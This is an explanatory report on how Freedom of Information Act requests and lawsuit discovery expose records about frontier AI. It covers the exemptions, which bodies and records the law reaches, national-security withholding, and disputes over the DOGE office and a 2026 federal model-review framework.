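# Freedom of Information Requests and Lawsuit Discovery as Sources of Public Knowledge about Frontier AI

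## How the two routes work and what there is to find out

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 United States statute, lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. Both can reveal documents about frontier AI (the most capable general AI models) that their holders would have preferred to keep private.

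FOIA requests and lawsuit discovery give access to different records. Most developers of frontier AI models are private firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and FOIA applies only to the government. A FOIA requester cannot get a memo from OpenAI's chief executive to its board unless a government agency has a copy, but someone suing OpenAI can demand the memo from the company if it is relevant to the case.

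### A FOIA request, step by step

*The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Sheffner, 2020), a Congressional Research Service overview, traces the statute to dissatisfaction with an older law that let agencies withhold records "in the public interest" and gave applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court. FOIA replaced the vague grounds with a fixed list of grounds for refusal and let applicants challenge refusals in court. Congress added the deadlines in 1974, according to the legislative history in the National Archives' *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026).

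Any person may file a freedom of information request, including non-citizens, companies, associations and foreign governments, although US intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments. Requesters do not have to give a reason. Their identity mostly affects the fees. Agencies may charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying, but may charge journalists and university researchers only for copying.

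The request goes to the agency likely to hold the records, and it must describe them well enough for an employee who knows the subject to find them with reasonable effort. "All agreements on model testing that the Department of Commerce signed with OpenAI in 2025" would probably be specific enough, but "everything about AI" would not. The requester can get only agency records, which are documents that a federal agency created or obtained and controls. FOIA does not require an agency to write a new document or answer a question.

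The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply. The statute, available on GovInfo, allows ten more working days in "unusual circumstances", such as a very large volume of records or the need to consult another agency. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that by the deadline an agency must at least state which documents it will produce and which exemptions it will claim. It must then produce the documents "promptly". Agencies often miss these deadlines. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates such requests for news outlets, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025 and that the backlog reached an all-time high.

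Next comes the search. The courts ask for a reasonable one, which need not turn up every last document, but as Sheffner points out, an inadequate search counts in law as an improper withholding. Officials then read what they have found and black out the parts that fall under an exemption, one of nine grounds on which an agency may withhold a record or part of it. The nine are:

1. Classified information: material that an official has marked secret under an executive order because disclosure could damage national security.
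2. Matters that relate solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another federal statute keeps from the public.
4. Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company.
5. Memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including advice that officials gave before a decision.
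6. Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy.
7. Law enforcement records, where release would do one of six listed harms, such as exposing a confidential source.
8. Reports on the examination or condition of banks and other financial institutions, for the use of their regulators.
9. Geological and geophysical data about wells.

Exemptions 1, 4 and 5 are the obvious obstacles to getting records about AI, since those records tend to concern national security, a company's secrets or a policy that officials are still debating. Exemption 5 also links the two routes, because it broadly lets an agency withhold from a requester what it could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit.

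An exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not by itself require it to. Since 2016, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and it must normally mark how much it removed and under which exemption. It cannot black out a passage in a relevant record merely because it is off topic. Occasionally an agency refuses to say whether the records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

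A requester who is unhappy with the decision has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and the agency has another 20 working days to rule on the appeal. After that, the requester can sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses its first deadline, the requester may skip the appeal and sue at once, but if the agency answers before the suit is filed, even late, the requester must appeal first.

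The formal rules in court favor the requester. The agency must prove that an exemption applies, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency's view, although in practice courts give the executive some deference on national security. But the requester has to argue about documents that only the other side has read. The usual remedy is a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists the withheld records and the exemption claimed for each without revealing their contents. Agencies also submit sworn statements from officials. A judge who finds the explanations inadequate may read the records in private, but judges generally reserve this for exceptional cases. A requester who wins gets an order for the records and may recover legal fees.

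The requester may publish anything the agency releases at any of these stages. Once people have requested a released record three times, the agency must also post it online.

### A civil lawsuit, step by step

The plaintiff in a FOIA suit is suing only to get documents. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff wants something else, such as money or an order that the defendant stop doing something, and documents come out through discovery as the case proceeds.

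The suit begins with a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' introduction, *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the plaintiff's injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has authority over the matter and asks for relief. The plaintiff needs standing, which means they must have suffered a harm connected to the matter in dispute, so curiosity about a company is not enough. A federal court also needs grounds to hear the case: a question of federal or constitutional law, the US government as a party, or a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000. The complaint is normally public from the start through PACER, the federal courts' online records system, so outsiders can read the accusations long before they can read any evidence.

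The defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint, but may file a motion to dismiss instead. It might argue that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the plaintiff lacks standing, or that the law offers no remedy for what the complaint alleges, even if the allegations are true. If the court dismisses a case against an AI company at this stage, the lawsuit may yield no internal documents.

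If the case survives, most of the information comes out through discovery. Each side must first identify, without being asked, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. Each side can then demand documents, send written questions that the other must answer, and take depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and the burden of producing it against the likely benefit.

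Privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit, and the standard example is a client's communications with a lawyer. A party that withholds material as privileged must say so and describe each item well enough for the opponent to contest the claim, much as a Vaughn index does for a FOIA requester. Commercial sensitivity gives less protection. A party may still have to give the other side a trade secret, but the judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see or use material exchanged in discovery. The party that wants the order must show good cause.

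At this point the public has seen nothing, because the parties exchange depositions and answers to document requests without filing them in court. They must not file them until they use them in the case or the judge orders it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Filing of Discovery Documents*. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, according to the U.S. Courts guide for reporters. The Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that pretrial depositions and written questions are not public components of a trial. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Discovery materials* notes that other courts have since cited the case when approving protective orders.

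Discovery material can become public when a party asks for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that no factual dispute needs one. To show what the facts are, the lawyers attach emails, memos and testimony to their briefs, which go into the case file. That file is subject to a presumption of public access, meaning that its documents are open unless someone shows a sufficient reason for secrecy. If the judge finds such a reason, the judge seals the document, which keeps it out of the public file. Even without sealing, outsiders see only a selection. The Tennessee court, for instance, lets parties file only the excerpts that bear directly on the question before the judge.

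The last stage of a lawsuit is settlement or trial, unless a ruling ends the case earlier. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, according to the U.S. Courts. Many settlements keep the terms and some of the evidence out of public view, so a company that fears how its emails would look in open court has a reason to pay to settle. If a case goes to trial, witnesses testify in public and the exhibits become public too, as happened in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's suit against the company behind ChatGPT.

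### The two routes side by side

| | FOIA request | Discovery in a civil lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any person or organisation except a federal agency | A party to a lawsuit, so in the first place someone with an injury to sue over |
| Whose documents it reaches | Those that a federal agency created or obtained and controls | Those of the opponent and of third parties, private companies included |
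| Whether it needs a reason | No | Yes: relevance to a claim or defence, and proportionality |
| Who decides on secrecy | The agency, then a judge if the requester sues | The parties at first, through privilege claims and agreed limits; a judge if they disagree |
| Whether the product is public by default | Yes: the requester may publish it | No: it goes to the opponent, and reaches the public mainly through court filings and trial |

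The last row matters most. A FOIA release goes to anyone who asks, while documents produced in discovery go first to the opposing party, which wants to win the case and has no duty to inform the public. Its lawyers may read a hundred thousand pages and file only the forty that help their client, so a document of great public interest can go unfiled if it proves nothing in the dispute.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *State & Federal Public Records Laws* (2025), advises litigants to use FOIA alongside discovery, because a requester need not show relevance and avoids disputes over cost and proportionality. If a business has given information to an agency and no exemption applies, an adversary may get it more easily through FOIA than through discovery. This is sound advice for someone in litigation with a heavily regulated company that routinely submits documents to federal agencies. It helps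 much less when the documents of interest never left the company, as is likely with an AI firm's internal arguments about its own models.

Another advantage of discovery is that lawyers can make people explain documents in depositions, whereas FOIA yields only documents that already exist. An email in which an executive writes "let's not wait for the tests" is ambiguous on its own, but a lawyer can question the executive under oath about which tests these were and why not to wait for them.

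### Six kinds of information about frontier AI

How much either route reveals depends on the question. Most of what outsiders ask about frontier AI falls into six kinds of information, and the documents for each tend to be held in different places.

1. Contracts and money. This includes what agencies pay for AI systems, and also what developers earn, what they spend on computing and what they have promised their investors. An agency will have its own contracts on file. The rest is mostly in company hands.
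2. Leaders' decisions and motives: why a developer released a model when it did, changed its legal structure or dismissed an executive. The evidence is in emails, messages, board minutes and memory, which makes testimony unusually valuable here.
3. Training data and methods, meaning the text, images and code from which a model learned, how the developer acquired them, and the techniques it used. Developers guard much of this as a trade secret.
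4. Capability and safety-test results. These show what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding ways into computer systems, and how well its safeguards hold. The unpublished results are the ones of interest, and copies may exist in government if an agency ran the tests or received a report.
5. Incidents, that is, cases in which a model or its developer caused harm or came close to it, security breaches included. An outsider wants to know what happened, but also when the company knew and whom it told.
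6. The terms on which government reviews or uses models: what an agency may test before release, what it may do with a model it has bought, and what each side has promised the other. At least one party to these arrangements is always an agency, so they look like natural material for FOIA, yet The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents about its framework for reviewing models, even after the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for them in September 2026.

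## Which AI records FOIA reaches

Protect Democracy's suit over the model-review framework has four defendants. Two, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, are clearly federal agencies. The other two, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, belong to the Executive Office of the President, where FOIA covers only some offices. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites the science office's FOIA regulations and those the cyber office proposed in March 2026 as evidence that FOIA covers both offices.

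FOIA applies only if the body holding a document is an "agency" and the document is an "agency record". If either condition fails, the government can withhold the document without claiming an exemption.

### What counts as an agency

FOIA defines an agency as any "authority of the Government of the United States". This includes executive and military departments, government corporations, government-controlled corporations, independent regulatory agencies and any "other establishment in the executive branch", including the Executive Office of the President. The definition excludes Congress and the federal courts, as Sheffner notes. It also excludes state governments, which have their own public records laws.

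FOIA does not cover the president's closest aides, or White House offices "whose sole function is to advise and assist the President", although the list, read literally, covers every office in the White House. The Supreme Court established this exclusion in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), a case about notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, some from his time as national security adviser. The quoted words come from a 1974 congressional report, which endorsed *Soucie v. David* (1971). In *Soucie*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a White House science office was an agency because it evaluated federal programs as well as advising the president.

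Under the test derived from *Soucie*, FOIA reaches a White House office only if the office has "substantial independent authority". Judges ask how closely the office works with the president, what power the president has delegated to it, and whether it has a self-contained structure. Courts have used this test to exempt the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Security Council.

The test matters less outside the White House, as a lawsuit over an AI commission showed. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary 15-member body led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to recommend policy on AI and defense. The commission opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public in its first year, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued for the commission's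 records. The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it could only make recommendations.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that FOIA applied to the commission. Congress had called it an "establishment in the executive branch", a phrase in FOIA's definition of an agency, and McFadden found that wording sufficient. In the same act, Congress had created another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and expressly exempted it from FOIA, but had not exempted the AI commission. The AI commission then began to release records.

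McFadden added that this would be "a much different case" if the commission were in the White House. In a second ruling in the same suit, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (District Court, 2020), he found, for a different legal purpose, that the commission lacked substantial independent authority. The same 15 people doing the same work would therefore probably not have been subject to FOIA if the commission had been in the Executive Office of the President.

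A legislature can also exempt a research body outright. In 2022, the UK Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, including work on AI safety, and exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organization. A requester can still ask ARIA's sponsoring government department for any correspondence the department holds.

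### The dispute over DOGE

The largest current dispute over the definition of an agency concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led in early 2025. President Trump placed its central office, the U.S. DOGE Service, in the Executive Office of the President. Four days later, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, requested the office's records. The office refused, saying it was not an agency.

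In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that DOGE was probably an agency subject to FOIA. He relied on public statements by Trump and Musk, DOGE's actions across the government, and the president's executive orders, which gave the office power to "implement" an agenda and not only to advise on it. The government then submitted a sworn statement from the office's acting head, Amy Gleason, that it had no such power. Cooper allowed CREW to use discovery, demanding documents and questioning Gleason under oath, to establish whether FOIA applied to DOGE.

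The Supreme Court narrowed CREW's discovery in June 2025. Its *Order List* (2025) states that agency status "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade", so CREW could not demand DOGE's recommendations to agencies to check whether the agencies had followed them. CREW dropped those requests, but the government also objected to the rest. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the remaining discovery would give CREW much of what it had requested under FOIA before any court had held that FOIA applies. It also argues that the president's orders gave the DOGE office only advisory tasks, and that the DOGE teams inside agencies worked under those agencies' authority.

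The first argument has some force, since the requests overlap. But a judge who may look only at executive orders and an official's sworn statement can do little to check whether they describe what the office does. CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026) warns that a president could then avoid FOIA by putting a powerful body in the Executive Office and leaving its authority vague. CREW also points out that other lawsuits against DOGE have already produced considerable discovery.

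The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear the case and will probably rule in the summer of 2027, according to FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026). Until it rules, the Court's order blocks the discovery. Anyone who seeks records from a new White House AI office could face the same preliminary dispute.

### What counts as an agency record

The Supreme Court set out the test for agency records in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). The agency must have created or obtained the document, and it must control the document at the time of the request, which means that the document came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. In that case, a publisher had asked the Justice Department for copies of court decisions in tax cases. The Court held that they were agency records, even though the department had not written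 them and anyone could get them from the courts.

A company's document can therefore become an agency record. If OpenAI sends the Commerce Department a report on a new model's hacking ability, the department's copy is normally an agency record, although OpenAI may have good grounds to ask the department to keep it secret. OpenAI's own copy and any drafts it never sent are not agency records.

When it is unclear whether an agency controls a document, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considers whether the author meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how much officials have read or relied on it, and how fully it has become part of the agency's files. A developer that lends an agency a report on condition that the agency return it could at least argue that it never gave up control.

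Federal funding alone does not make a private organization's files agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that had received about $15 million in federal grants. The government had a right to obtain the data but had not exercised that right. The Supreme Court held that FOIA covers records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. The Court left open whether the result would differ if an agency supervised a grantee almost day to day.

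Contractors start from the same position, but the government often directs them more closely. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that survey data on a contractor's computer tapes were agency records. The agency had ordered the survey, relied on the results, barred the contractor from releasing them and planned to take the tapes when the project ended. Lawyers call this constructive control, meaning control of a document without physically holding it.

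In 2007, Congress amended FOIA to cover agency records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". An agency's files therefore remain subject to FOIA when they are stored on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. The amendment does not cover documents a contractor writes for its own use while doing a job for the government.

### Outside advisers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many groups of outside government advisers to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available without waiting for a FOIA request, subject to FOIA's exemptions. McFadden held in 2020 that the AI commission had to obey this law as well as FOIA.

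The act is at issue in a lawsuit that CREW and two other groups filed on November 2, 2026, over Project Meridian. This Pentagon panel on the "future of warfare" is led by Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. In *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026), CREW accuses the Pentagon of taking secret advice from contractors who stand to profit from it. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, another plaintiff, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon is trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that this does not match the memo describing the panel's work (*Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026).

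If Meridian is an advisory committee, the law covers its working papers and drafts. If it is a contractor, a requester can generally get only the records that Meridian sends to the Pentagon or that the Pentagon effectively controls.

### Officials' prompts

Officials now use chatbots to research, summarize and draft, so their prompts (the instructions they type) can reveal how they reached a decision. Whether a requester can get these prompts depends partly on the Federal Records Act, which governs what agencies must keep. The Supreme Court held in *Kissinger* that FOIA does not require agencies to keep documents, so a FOIA request cannot recover a prompt that nobody saved.

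The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt is probably a record if the agency saves it in its own system and someone circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. A chat history that an official keeps only as a reminder is probably a personal file. The agency has not necessarily "received" a history that exists only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers. Some prompts that count as records are "transitory", and the agency may destroy them once it no longer needs them.

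This resembles a distinction that the federal appeals court in Washington drew under FOIA in 1984. It held that an official's daily agendas were agency records because staff received copies, while calendars kept for the official's own convenience were not. But a calendar rarely influences a decision, whereas a chatbot's answer may, even if the official shows it to nobody. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to record their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

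A lawsuit may show how much the Pentagon has kept of the defense secretary's and other senior officials' generative AI use. The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet, requested records of that use in July 2026 and sued on September 15 after the department missed its deadline, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). Prompts that officials typed into GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal, should be easier to get than prompts from personal ChatGPT accounts, because the department is more likely to have stored them.

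FOIA does not cover the president's own chatbot prompts. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of those prompts. The public generally cannot request presidential records until five years after the president leaves office, and some stay closed for up to 12 years.

### One AI project in four designs

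These rules would matter a great deal in a nationalized AI project, a hypothetical program in which the government owns or directs frontier AI development. Suppose such a project trains a new model, and a test shows that the model can break into a power company's network. The project's files contain the raw test results and emails in which staff argue about whether to continue training. The project's director also sends a five-page summary to the secretary of energy. Much of this might be classified, but an agency can claim FOIA's exemption for classified information only for records that FOIA covers.

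| Design | Raw test results | Staff emails | Summary sent to the secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| White House office | Covered only if the office has substantial independent authority | Same condition | Usually covered, unless the White House keeps control of it |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Depends on the contract and on commercial value | Mostly covered if the contract makes them government property | Covered |
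| Private company under contract | Covered only if an agency obtains or effectively controls them | Usually not covered | Covered |

A new agency would be the most open design because its employees' emails would be agency records from the first day, unlike those at OpenAI or Anthropic now. But Congress could exempt the agency from FOIA with one sentence in its founding statute, as it did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

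Whether FOIA reaches a White House office would depend on how the president set it up. An office that hires engineers, runs data centers and decides when to release a model does far more than advise, so under *Soucie* it should count as an agency. But the president could reserve those decisions and have other departments carry them out, so that on paper the office only assists. A requester could still ask those departments for their own files. Access to their copies of White House documents would be less certain, because the Washington appeals court ruled in 2013 that the White House had kept control of certain visitor logs even though the Secret Service, an agency, had created them.

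Contractors already run some government laboratories, such as Los Alamos, where the Department of Energy owns the site and a private organization employs the scientists. The department's FOIA regulations go further than *Forsham* requires. If a contract makes the contractor's records government property, the department will release them even when only the contractor holds them, unless an exemption applies. The exception is technical data with commercial value, which are available only if the government itself has them. At an AI laboratory, that exception could cover many of the test results and most of the training methods.

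If a private company worked under contract to an agency, a requester could get the contract, the company's reports to the agency and its emails with officials. Records of the company's internal arguments about the model would stay private unless the agency supervised the work closely enough to control them, as in *Burka*. Officials who wanted to limit disclosure could read the test results at the company's offices and take no copies, which would probably leave a requester with only the officials' notes. If the government bought and ran the company, the company might become a "Government controlled corporation" and therefore an agency subject to FOIA itself.

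The trained model is a harder case than any of the documents. The National Archives treats AI models written by or for an agency as likely federal records, which the agency must manage properly, but that status does not by itself require the agency to release them under FOIA. In 1998 a federal court in California held that video-conferencing software from a laboratory working for the Department of Energy was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the department operated or made decisions. The government could make the same argument about a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The argument would be much less convincing for the test results, because officials would presumably use them to decide whether to release the model.

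## National security as a ground for refusing a request

Even where FOIA covers the records of a government AI project, the agency holding them could withhold them on national security grounds. It could cite Exemption 1, which protects classified information, or Exemption 3, which protects information that another statute keeps from the public. Agencies often claim both for the same document, since a judge who rejects one may accept the other.

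### Exemption 1: classified information

An agency that claims Exemption 1 must show that an executive order allows secrecy for this kind of information and that an official properly classified it under that order. The president therefore writes the criteria and can change them without Congress. The order in force is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. It sets four conditions for classifying new information:

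1. The decision comes from an official with "original classification authority". The president, the vice president and certain agency heads have this authority and can delegate it. Other employees may only carry existing markings over when they quote or summarize a classified document.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information concerns one of eight subjects. Those most relevant to AI are intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
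4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The official then chooses a level: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

The second condition limits officials' power to classify private research. If OpenAI finds that its model can shut down a power grid, officials cannot classify the company's own test results merely because the results are dangerous. They can classify a government test of the same model, or a study OpenAI conducts for the government.

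Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. They may classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only if they consider each document separately and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official directs or takes part in the review.

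In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges could not question whether a document was properly classified. Congress overturned that result in 1974, over President Gerald Ford's veto, and told judges to decide the question for themselves, reading the document in private if necessary. But the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified records.

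In the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., an agency that withholds a document on national security grounds wins if its statement is reasonably specific, its explanation is "logical" or "plausible", and nothing in the evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. The judge checks that the right official followed the right procedure, that the executive order on classification covers the subject, and that the agency has released everything it can separate from the secret parts. An agency can meet this standard even if the judge would have released the document.

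### Exemption 3: secrecy under other statutes

Under Exemption 3, a judge asks whether the statute the agency relies on qualifies and whether it covers the record. A statute qualifies if it leaves the agency no choice about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of information to be withheld. A statute enacted after late October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. The agency does not have to show that the record is classified, and the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm does not apply.

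The National Security Act of 1947 is one of the four statutes that matter most for AI. It protects intelligence sources and methods, which could include how an intelligence agency uses a model to sort intercepted messages.

The National Security Agency Act of 1959 is broader. Section 6 lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, withhold information about its organization, functions, staff and "activities" without showing that release would cause harm. The NSA now has a role in reviewing frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directed the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop the benchmarks that determine which models qualify. Section 6 would probably cover the NSA's records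 of that work even if they were unclassified.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "Restricted Data", meaning information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of such material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. If a tester got a chatbot to produce accurate details of a bomb's design, the transcript could be Restricted Data. The government has long maintained that the law covers even information that private people work out for themselves, but courts have never fully settled the point.

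Finally, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about threats to computer systems. The "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they share under the act are exempt from FOIA. An indicator might be a newly discovered software flaw or a malware signature, and a defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping an attack. If an AI company reported a flaw that its model had found in banking software, an agency would have to withhold the report.

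### CIA v. Sims and the mosaic argument

The Supreme Court interpreted the National Security Act of 1947 broadly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s that funded research on controlling human behavior, including experiments that gave people drugs without their knowledge. Two requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers involved. At least 80 institutions and 185 researchers had taken part, many of them at universities.

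A lower court had held that someone is an intelligence source only if the CIA could not have obtained the information without promising confidentiality. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that a source is anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information that the agency needs for its intelligence work. The CIA could therefore withhold the researchers' names. It could also withhold the names of their institutions, because a foreign government might use them to identify the researchers. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but objected that the definition would protect even sources that nobody had reason to keep secret.

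Under this definition, an AI company that tested a model for the CIA could be an intelligence source, and the agency could withhold the company's name.

The reasoning about institutions is an example of the mosaic argument, which holds that the government may withhold harmless facts because an adversary can combine them into a harmful one. The executive order includes a version of this argument, which lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that itself meets the order's conditions. For example, the dates on which the government tested various models may each be harmless, but together with the companies' release dates they might show which model worried officials enough to delay its release.

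The mosaic argument is sometimes right, since intelligence analysts do piece together scattered information. But it is very hard to disprove, because the agency does not have to show what the pieces would reveal together, and the requester cannot know which other pieces an adversary holds. David Pozen, a law professor, made this objection in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) and urged judges to ask agencies to explain specifically how the pieces would fit together.

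### Refusing to say whether records exist

An agency may give a Glomar response when the existence or absence of records is itself secret. It must usually justify this response in a sworn statement, and the judge asks whether confirming or denying that the records exist would reveal something that an exemption protects.

The NSA has used section 6 to refuse even to say whether it holds records. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and newspapers soon reported that it had turned to the NSA for help. EPIC, the privacy group that later sued the AI commission, requested the agency's communications with Google. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and in 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, even though some of the records might have been unsolicited letters from Google. The court accepted that confirming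 such records existed could reveal whether the NSA had considered a particular threat worth its attention.

A requester who asked today for the NSA's emails with OpenAI about a particular model could receive the same answer. Requesters usually try to overcome it by showing that the government has officially acknowledged the information. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the same appeals court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the president and senior officials had discussed the strikes in public. Leaks and anonymous remarks to reporters generally do not count as official acknowledgment.

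The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which won the drone case, sued the NSA in April 2024 for studies, plans and reports on how the agency uses AI and how this affects privacy. A Glomar response would be hard to defend for these records, because the NSA has spoken publicly about adopting AI and Congress had required some of the reports. The NSA can much more easily justify withholding their contents under section 6, since almost any account of how a spy agency uses AI describes its activities. The ACLU has a better chance of obtaining general privacy rules than a list of systems and their targets.

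### How often judges overrule the government

Paul Verkuil, a scholar of administrative law, compared outcomes under different standards of review in *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002). Federal district judges ruled against the agency in about 10 percent of FOIA cases from the 1990s and in about half of Social Security disability cases. Judges are supposed to defer to the agency in disability cases and to decide FOIA cases afresh, so agencies would be expected to lose more often in FOIA cases.

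The comparison has limits. Verkuil counted FOIA cases of every kind, and the rate for classified records alone is probably lower. But agencies often release documents after a requester sues and before a judge rules, and a count of rulings does not include these partial victories. Requesters may also bring weaker cases than disability claimants do. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless judges defer to agencies in practice.

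Judges have reasonable grounds for deferring to officials. Wrongly ordering a release is the harder mistake to correct, because the document cannot be taken back, while a withheld document can be requested again later. Officials may also know something about an adversary that makes an ordinary-looking sentence revealing. The Court relied on this second reason in *Sims*, writing that the CIA's director is familiar with "the whole picture" and judges are not.

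But officials have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, and nobody punishes them for classifying too much. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, then solicitor general, asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. Deference to agencies is also hard to reconcile with the 1974 amendments, which Congress passed because it did not want agencies to make the final decision.

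The argument that courts should defer to an agency's expertise is weaker for AI than usual. Many of the people who best understand what a frontier model can do work for companies and outside testing groups, and a judge could ask them whether a given test result would help an attacker. These experts would know less about what foreign governments have already found out, so deferring to the agency makes more sense on that question. Courts have little reason to defer on how a review process works or which legal authority it rests on.

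### The White House's framework for reviewing models

The June 2026 executive order on AI security also required a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model, and "trusted partners" would then get it before the general public. The order called for a "classified benchmarking process" to decide which models were covered, but did not describe the framework itself as classified.

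Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. In response, the company suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government at first let only unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the restrictions on June 30. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws found with AI's help.

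On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day several large technology companies came to Washington to review the framework, which *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described as the current draft. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), the reasons given for keeping it from everyone else were national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works".

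On August 7 Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved, and for GOLD EAGLE's terms, participants and legal authority. It also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA provides when there is an urgent need to inform the public.

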